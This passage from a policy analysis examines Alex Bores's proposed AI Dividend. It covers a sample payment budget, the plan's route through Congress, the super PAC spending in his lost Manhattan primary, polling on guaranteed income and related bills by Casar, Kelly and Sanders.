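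This evidence is stronger than any from the retraining studies, and it comes from displaced American workers. *Kelly Releases AI for America*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, cites a possible 12 million job transitions by 2030 as demand grows in some fields and shrinks in others. Wage insurance would suit that kind of disruption. It would not help if there were no other jobs to take, which is the situation Bores's plan is meant for. A drafter could still apply the same principle by letting people keep part of the dividend when they accept lower-paid work.

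### Giving people shares beforehand

Vice President JD Vance prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* (Morales, 2026). Pre-distribution generally means giving people assets or bargaining power early, so that they earn more and the government has less to redistribute later. President Trump has talked about something similar, saying that pieces of the AI companies "could be given to the American public," as quoted by Saunders in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*.

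Ownership has advantages. It needs no trigger or proof of job loss, and a later Congress would find it harder to take shares out of people's accounts than to cancel a payment. The 2025 tax law set a small precedent by putting $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028.

The amounts are too small to insure anyone, though. In early December 2026, 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic together was worth about $160 billion, or $600 per adult. If both companies tripled in value, each adult's shares would be worth $1,800, a week and a half of the median full-time worker's pay. A surgeon with a secure job would get the same amount as a call-center worker who had just lost one. If the aim is to spread AI's gains, giving people shares is a reasonable way to do it, but Bores's comparison with fire insurance implies concentrating the money on people who lose their jobs.

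### A sample payment and its budget

A drafter who accepted that reasoning might write these rules, with illustrative numbers:

- while the national trigger is on, the program pays $1,000 a month, for up to 24 months, to adults under 67 who have been out of work for at least six months and want a job;
- recipients must have worked or finished their education within the past three years, but they don't have to show that AI was responsible;
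- a recipient who takes a job paying less than the previous one keeps $500 a month until the 24 months end;
- the payment is tax-free and does not reduce food, housing or medical benefits;
- training gets $500 million a year and oversight gets $100 million, starting as soon as the token tax does.

In most states, a laid-off worker would start receiving the dividend as regular unemployment benefits ran out. Graduates would receive neither payment during the six-month wait. Congress could shorten their wait to three months, at some extra cost.

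Suppose again that AI displaces three million people, of whom two million keep looking for work. About nine million people would be unemployed. In 2025, roughly a quarter of unemployed people had been looking for more than six months. Applying that share and adding the one million who gave up looking gives about 3.3 million recipients and about $40 billion a year in payments. Both figures could be higher, because some people who had left the labor force earlier would also qualify.

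In the table, taxable AI sales average $100 billion a year for three years. The trigger then starts payments, and sales rise to $400 billion, $600 billion and $1 trillion. The tax rate is 3%, suspending the write-off adds $6.5 billion a year once payments begin, and the warrants have not yet paid anything. The table leaves out interest and the cost of the $500 payments.

| | Revenue | Spending | Result |
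|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3, before payments | $9 billion | $1.8 billion | $7.2 billion saved |
| Year 4 | $18.5 billion | $40.6 billion | Reserve used up, $14.9 billion borrowed |
| Year 5 | $24.5 billion | $40.6 billion | $16.1 billion borrowed |
| Year 6 | $36.5 billion | $40.6 billion | $4.1 billion borrowed |

The reserve lasts about four months in year 4, even with that year's revenue. By the end of year 6, the program owes about $35 billion. If OpenAI and Anthropic then tripled in value, the warrants would be worth more than four times the debt. If twice as many people needed payments and AI sales were the same, the debt would be about $155 billion, and the warrants would barely cover it.

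If the warrants paid nothing, the government would have to repay the debt from the token tax. At $1 trillion in yearly sales, that would take a little over a year for the smaller debt and more than five years for the larger one, provided the payments to recipients had stopped. Congress should therefore set a borrowing limit by law and specify what happens when borrowing reaches it. Raising the token tax automatically would be better than cutting the payments, since recipients would have the least room to adjust.

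## Getting the plan enacted

The AI Dividend had no sponsor in Congress in December 2026. Bores had hoped to take it there himself, but he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by about four percentage points. Several members of Congress have introduced bills with similar parts, and President Trump has spoken favorably of public stakes in AI companies, but the full plan is unlikely to become law before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

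### The route through Congress

Tax bills must start in the House, where the Ways and Means Committee would take up the token tax and the changes to depreciation and the payroll tax. The Finance Committee would do the same in the Senate. Other committees would probably claim jurisdiction over the warrants, the training money and the oversight of AI, and any of them could stall a bill that contained the whole plan.

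Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. AI regulation will therefore almost certainly need support from both parties, according to KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). A party with 52 senators would need eight from the other side. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House.

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate change taxes and spending by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Republicans used it for the 2025 tax law. The token tax and the payments would probably qualify, but new safety rules for AI companies would not. Reconciliation also cannot change Social Security, so a payroll tax cut might need a separate bill. The president would still have to sign each bill.

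The Congressional Budget Office would have to estimate the cost of payments that might never begin. For uncertain events, it generally multiplies the cost by the probability. If payments would cost $40 billion a year and the office estimated a 10% chance of them, it would count $4 billion. A 3% token tax on $133 billion of AI sales would raise about $4 billion and so appear to cover the cost, but in a year when payments went out, it would cover only a tenth of them. The low estimate would make the bill easier to pass, though members could vote for it without considering how much the program might have to borrow.

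### The money for and against Bores

Most of the outside money in Bores's race came from super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, opposed him. Its main funders are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI rules, funded groups that supported him. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

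News reports gave very different totals because they counted different things.

| Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $7.6 million | Leading the Future's spending against Bores by mid-June |
| $8.2 million | Its final spending against him |
| "Over $10 million" | Spending for Bores by mid-June, or Bores's own figure for the spending against him |
| $19 million | Spending for Bores by pro-safety groups, as reported after the primary |
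| $27 million | The $19 million for him plus about $8 million against him |
| $39 million to more than $40 million | All outside spending in the race, including $10 million from Michael Bloomberg for Lasher |

Both mid-June figures come from *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The final figure for spending against Bores comes from *Think Big* (Transformer, 2026), part of a tracker based on federal filings. Think Big is the committee Leading the Future used to oppose him. The total for the race comes from *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026), which also used federal records.

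Bores said on election night that his opponents had spent more than $10 million. Leading the Future had pledged that much, but the filings show it spent less. The groups supporting him spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future. One of them, funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, spent $3.3 million.

### Why Leading the Future opposed him

Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to set the rules instead of the states. It opposed the original version of Bores's RAISE Act, accepted the weaker one and called his views extreme. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told Brown and colleagues that Anthropic, its investors and groups it funds had set out to get Bores elected to Congress. Bores said Leading the Future's donors targeted him because his law frightened them.

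The timing fits Bores's account better. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would target him, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that by February 19, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against him, while the Anthropic-backed side was just starting to spend, with $450,000. That makes it hard to accept Leading the Future's claim to The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" started the spending war.

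Lasher's case complicates both accounts. He cosponsored the RAISE Act and drew no comparable attack, so the network was not punishing everyone who supported the law. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Attacking the law's author would send that signal more clearly than attacking a cosponsor.

Leading the Future chose to oppose Bores five months before he announced the dividend, so the dividend cannot have been the reason. The network had already spent more than $2.4 million against him by April 9, according to *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026). About 70% of its spending came after that date. The dividend might have encouraged some of this later spending, but campaigns usually spend most heavily just before an election.

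None of the ads described in the main news accounts mentioned the dividend. An early one said laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation," KERA News reported. Others attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, although Joe Lonsdale, one of its founders, is a donor to Leading the Future. The omission of the dividend suggests the network saw better lines of attack in a Democratic primary, where a tax on AI companies to pay workers might have been popular.

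### What the primary result shows

With 87% of ballots counted, Lasher had 40,106 votes (39.1%) and Bores had 35,822 (35%), according to *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (Strauss, 2026). Jack Schlossberg came third in the eight-way race with about 10%. Democrats outnumber Republicans by more than six to one in the district, so the primary effectively decided who would hold the seat.

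Bores, a candidate known for regulating AI, came close to winning in a wealthy Manhattan district, with a lot of outside help. His loss doesn't show that voters rejected the dividend, because Lasher had other advantages. He had worked for Governor Kathy Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and both supported him. He also had Bloomberg's $10 million and the support of most of the West Side's political establishment.

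City & State (2026) reported in February that almost half of the money Bores had raised came from California. Berkeley, a city of about 122,000 people, supplied 17% of his total, more than Manhattan's 16%. His opponents could use that to portray him as a candidate for one side of the AI industry, and Schlossberg told him he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

The effect of the ads is even harder to determine. They might have cost Bores a race he would otherwise have won, or the money on his side might have turned a large defeat into a narrow one. Both sides commissioned polls in March that supposedly showed their spending was working, but their results differed starkly, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. KERA News concluded that the ads and mailers mostly raised Bores's profile.

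NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race. The victory was limited, because the group wants lighter regulation and Lasher, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, pledged to pursue the same regulatory agenda as Bores. On election night, Lasher told Anthropic and OpenAI that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, had said before the vote that his side would "win either way."

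Lasher's pledge makes him a plausible ally for anyone trying to revive the dividend, but supporting safety rules does not commit him to a new tax or cash payments, so a sponsor would still have to persuade him to support both.

### How support changes with the question

Gioino reported that in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The result is weak evidence of support for the AI Dividend, because a person can want safety testing and oppose a new tax.

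Older polls about guaranteed income cover a policy closer to Bores's plan. Their results vary with the question's wording about jobs and who would get the money.

| What the pollster asked about | Sample | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2017: a guaranteed income to cover everyone's basic needs, if machines could do most human jobs | 4,135 adults | 60% |
| Gallup and Northeastern University, 2017: a universal basic income to help people who lose jobs to AI | 3,297 adults | 48% |
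| Pew, 2020: about $1,000 a month for all adult citizens, whether or not they work | 11,001 adults | 45% |

The first question, which got the most support, asked people to imagine that machines had already taken over most work. The third asked about paying everyone now. Bores's plan would start only after displacement, so the first result may better indicate how people would feel once payments were due, while the third may be closer to how they would react to a bill today. The comparison is rough because the polls came from different years, all before ChatGPT's release.

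Public support also depends on who pays. In the Gallup survey, about 80% of those who supported a basic income wanted companies that benefit from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, but fewer than half were willing to pay more themselves. That is encouraging for a token tax, as long as voters think AI companies would bear it. Opponents would say the companies would pass the tax on in their prices, which is at least partly true.

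None of the three polls included a question about public stakes in AI companies. Support for taxing a company is a poor guide to support for owning part of it, and few people know what a warrant is. A campaign for the plan should test support for public stakes before relying on it. It could ask 1,000 people about "a public share of AI profits" and another 1,000 about "government warrants on AI company stock." With samples that size, a difference of less than about four points between the groups could easily be chance.

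Saunders argues that the public wants jobs more than checks. Pew's 2017 survey only weakly supports this. Asked to imagine machines doing most jobs, 58% of respondents favored a national service program that would pay people to work, about the same as the 60% who favored a guaranteed income. A plan that offered both might therefore be more popular than either Bores's or Greg Casar's side of the argument suggests.

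A bigger obstacle may be that voters care more about other issues. Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39, according to Rogelberg. A member of Congress could support the plan in principle, never vote on it, and lose little support from voters.

### Trump and the Republicans

Trump is closest to Bores on public stakes in AI companies, which he described in June as a "partnership with the American people." A Republican president who wants the public to profit from these companies gives the warrants a chance they would not normally have. But the government could accept donated shares without passing any of Bores's taxes or promising displaced workers anything.

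Trump's other policies suggest he would not support the plan. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, The New Republic reported. A new federal tax on AI use would be hard to reconcile with that aim. Several of the largest donors to Leading the Future are also major donors to Trump.

Trump's advisers have also been hostile to cash payments. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, dismissed as a left-wing fantasy the idea that people would live on government benefits instead of working. He was talking about permanent support for everyone, not emergency payments, but a sponsor who wants Trump's signature would still do better to call the program insurance for workers than a basic income.

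Republicans in Congress disagree about taxing AI. Senator Mike Rounds opposes it because he thinks it would slow American companies, but Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call in June that the push to tax them was "not bad." Hawley had worked with Mark Warner, a Democrat, on the bill to make employers report AI layoffs. One sympathetic Republican could help start a bipartisan bill but would not get it to 60 votes in the Senate.

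Casar's, Kelly's and Sanders's bills will expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Trump will still have his veto, whichever party controls each chamber. Democrats could use hearings and votes to prepare a bill for a later president, but they could not enact one over his veto without many Republican votes.

The lack of visible layoffs also weakens the case for acting now. Sam Altman said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation told Roll Call that AI critics' worst predictions about the labor market had not come true, and he wanted to stick to tax reforms that would make sense anyway. Bores's fire-insurance argument is a fair answer, but members of Congress would still have to vote for a tax that companies would notice immediately and a benefit that workers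 might never need.

### Whether AI companies accepted the challenge

In his Axios interview, Bores challenged AI companies to support his plan. None of the leading ones appears to have done so, but their executives have supported parts of it, usually ones they proposed themselves.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a 3% tax on AI revenue in May 2025, almost a year before Bores's memo. OpenAI has offered the government up to 5% of its shares, and Altman would now rather give people an ownership stake than cash. Elon Musk wants the government to send everyone a "universal high income." Saunders notes that Bernie Sanders asked Musk, who opposes a 5% tax on his wealth, how he would pay for it.

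A bill's sponsor could use these statements. If Amodei testified for a 3% tax and Altman for a public stake, opponents would find it harder to say that either policy would destroy the industry. But companies may support an idea while it is vague and resist the bill that would make them pay. Bores's challenge would be a better test of their support if it specified a tax rate, a strike price and a percentage.

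Saunders also warns that the companies can take back what they offer. He acknowledges Germany's social insurance as a counterexample, since it lasted even though Otto von Bismarck created it in the 1880s to weaken the socialists. But Bismarck ran the government and could make employers pay. An AI company that designs its own contribution has much less reason to make it permanent, so Congress should write the terms into law even if the companies volunteer.

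### Bills that resemble the plan

Three bills introduced after Bores's memo contain similar ideas. Casar's would tax AI use, Sanders's would take stock for a public fund, and Mark Kelly's would tax AI firms to help workers. Most of these ideas are older than Bores's plan, so the similarities may not be due to his influence.

Sanders adapted his proposal from one by two law professors. In September 2025, seven months before the memo, Kelly had called for a fund paid for by AI companies. Altman had pitched a government stake to Trump earlier that year. Casar's tax resembles Bores's more closely, but Casar rejects the cash payments central to Bores's plan. None of the three bills uses warrants, the most distinctive part of the AI Dividend.

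A sponsor who credited Bores, or a bill that copied his combination of economic triggers, warrants and payments, would be better evidence of his influence. The simplest explanation for the resemblance is that several politicians were responding to the same worry about jobs and the same growing companies. That is good for the plan's prospects, because it means the ideas do not depend on Bores holding office.

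Casar and Kelly introduced their bills after Bores lost, which also suggests that the campaign against him did not frighten everyone away from taxing AI. This evidence is only partial, because nobody can count the members who stayed quiet. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash during the general election campaign, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarized an analysis by The Intercept. Kovacevich doubts that the two sides will soon fight another battle like the one over Bores.

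### What Who Decides could do

Bores launched his nonprofit, Who Decides, in September with Anna Myers, his former chief of staff. It had raised $10 million by then and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027, Gioino reported. Bores plans to work in 11 battleground states through groups already active there.

The plan probably needs a different president to become law, so launching it ahead of the 2028 election is good timing. Bores said that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, along with 16 members of Congress in the week before the launch. All of them were Democrats. The members of Congress got in touch after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and drew Washington's attention to AI safety. If one of those candidates adopted the dividend and won in 2028, the dividend would have a much better chance of passing than any bill has now.

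However, Bores has not made Who Decides a campaign for the dividend. Its partner groups will develop their own agendas, and those worried about chatbots in schools or catastrophic risks may have no view on payroll taxes. The minimum they agree on might therefore include independent oversight, which many of them want, but not the dividend.

### Passing the plan in pieces

Congress does not have to pass every part at once. The parts differ in how much they lose by waiting, which suggests an order for a drafter who cannot get the whole plan through:

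1. In 2027, pass the reporting requirements for AI layoffs and pay for better job data. These have sponsors in both parties and cost little.
2. If the White House negotiates stakes with AI companies, pass a law that takes them as warrants and reserves the proceeds for displaced workers.
3. Put the token tax in the next large tax bill whose sponsors have the votes, and start building a reserve.
4. Write the trigger and the payment amount into the same law as the tax, so that payments can begin without another vote.

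Delay matters most for the warrants, because the public gains nothing from any rise in share prices before Congress sets the strike price. If the tax is delayed, the government loses only the revenue it would have raised in the meantime.

Congress could pass the payments late more easily than any other part of the plan. In March 2020, the Senate approved the first pandemic relief payments by 96 votes to 0. A sudden wave of AI layoffs might produce a similar vote, even from members who would oppose the AI Dividend today. The government would then have to borrow nearly all the money, and it might send checks to everyone because it had no system for finding people who had lost work.

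Passing the tax without the payments would carry a different risk, because other politicians already have plans for the money. Elizabeth Warren, for example, wants taxes on AI to help pay for health care, jobs and education. Saunders expects a similar fight over any public fund, in which the left would want to spend it on services and the right would prefer individual checks. If the law only promised to help displaced workers later, the reserve would be easy to divert to other uses. Naming the payment and its trigger in the tax law would give those workers a legal claim, and a future Congress would have to vote openly to take it away.
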